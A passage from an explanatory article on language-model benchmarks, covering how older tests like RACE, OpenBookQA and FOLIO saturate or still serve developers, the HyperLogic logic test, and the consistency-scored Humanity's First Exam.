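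The same five models are far apart on harder tests. The gap between best and worst is 15.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and 18.2 on GPQA. NVIDIA's own model leads on both, though its lead on GPQA is somewhat suspect because the practice questions had helped so much there.

Many logic tests also no longer separate strong models well. *HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, gave three strong models 200 questions from each of seven existing logic tests, not including ReClor. On five of the tests, the models scored within three points of each other, and on three of those five they all scored between 97% and 100%.

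On FOLIO, one of the other tests, all three models scored between 84.5% and 86.0%. An audit had found that 42.5% of the translations into formal logic behind FOLIO's answers were wrong, and correcting the answers changed models' scores by 11 to 23 points. Errors in a test can therefore stop it from separating models even when their scores are well below 100%.

The best and worst of the three models are 32 points apart on the Chinese researchers' own test. Each of its 195 items describes a long, complicated situation and asks several questions about it. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly but only 77.6% of the items. Most of the gap between the models comes from harder questions rather than the strict scoring, since the best and worst were already 25 points apart on the individual questions.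 AI agents had rewritten the questions several times. Logic solvers then worked out the answers, and the researchers released an item only if two independent translations into formal logic gave the same answers.

### What the old tests are still for

RACE still separates small models. On LLM Reference's list, four Apple models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters scored 30.9%, 33.1%, 36.5% and 38.8%, from smallest to largest. Such scores are barely above chance and would be of little use to a buyer, but they help a developer check whether a larger version has learned anything more.

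Researchers also use the tests to choose between versions of one model. Teknium and colleagues trained their Hermes models with four passes through the training data and kept the version that did best on a mixture of tests, one of which averaged seven older benchmarks including OpenBookQA and HellaSwag. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.0%, 49.2%, 49.4% and 46.2% on OpenBookQA after the four passes. The first three scores differ by only one or two questions, which is noise. The last score is 16 questions lower than the third, and the average over the seven benchmarks also fell. Together, these drops were a reasonable sign that training had gone on too long. Teknium and colleagues then reported final scores on several of the same tests, and those scores are slightly inflated because they had picked the version partly for doing well on them.

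Developers also use these tests to check that a design change has done no harm. *Nemotron-TwoTower* describes a model that NVIDIA built from an ordinary language model. The new model writes in blocks, starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps, instead of adding one token at a time. It generates text 2.42 times as fast as the original and keeps 98.7% of its quality. Both models scored 88.90% on RACE, but this is limited evidence that the change did no harm, because choosing an option after a long passage may hardly involve the part NVIDIA changed. On MMLU-Pro, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the new model scored 1.7 points lower.

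Other researchers need questions with known answers more than they need a ranking. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) wanted to use a model's written reasoning or internal state to predict whether its final answer was right. They had six open-weight reasoning models answer 10,000 questions, 1,000 from each of ten datasets, including OpenBookQA and ReClor, and trained small classifiers on the results. They then tested the classifiers on other material, such as law and medicine.

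The best classifier for ranking answers scored 0.672, meaning that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The method with the most accurate confidence estimates still missed the true accuracy by about 15 points on average. Easy tests also provide few wrong answers for a classifier to learn from. QwQ-32B, one of the six models, would have supplied only about 60 wrong answers in 1,000 if it did as well on ReClor's training questions as on the development set.

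### An exam that people find easy

Most new benchmarks are harder than the ones they replace. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead returns to the idea behind SWAG and HellaSwag, which is to test whether machines can answer questions that almost anyone can. Its 544 questions, which Google published in November 2026, include how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

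The researchers began with social media posts showing silly mistakes by leading models. They sorted the mistakes into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that it was easy to explain, that ordinary people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd. Each question they kept could then start a family of four closely related questions, and the final exam has 136 such families.

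Choosing questions that models had missed is open to Bowman and Dahl's objection to filtered tests, since a model unlike the five used for filtering might gain an advantage. But this filter was much looser than SWAG's, because a question needed only one wrong answer in 20 attempts to get through. If every model had a 3% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, the question would still have got through about 46% of the time. So some of the exam's questions are probably no harder for models than many that the filter rejected.

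That would ruin a test of what models can do at their best, but Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often models fail. The best five of the 18 models they tested scored 96% to 98% on a single try, so by the usual standards the exam would have been saturated on the day it appeared. The researchers counted a family of related questions as solved only if a model was consistently right on all of them over repeated tries. By that measure the top five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among a dozen models whose results the paper charts, the weakest solved only 18.6% of the families, although all twelve could solve at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough.

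On the four older tests, models have nearly always been scored on one answer per question, so a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly gets about the same score as one that is always right on 97% of the questions. The difference matters to someone who relies on a model every day. The first model would get any particular question right four times in a row only 89% of the time, while the second would fail every time on the same few questions, which its user could learn to avoid.

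About 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from questions that depend on a picture, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these than on text questions. The four older tests could not have revealed this weakness. SWAG has only the captions of its videos, and when Lai and colleagues built RACE, they removed every exam question that came with a picture.
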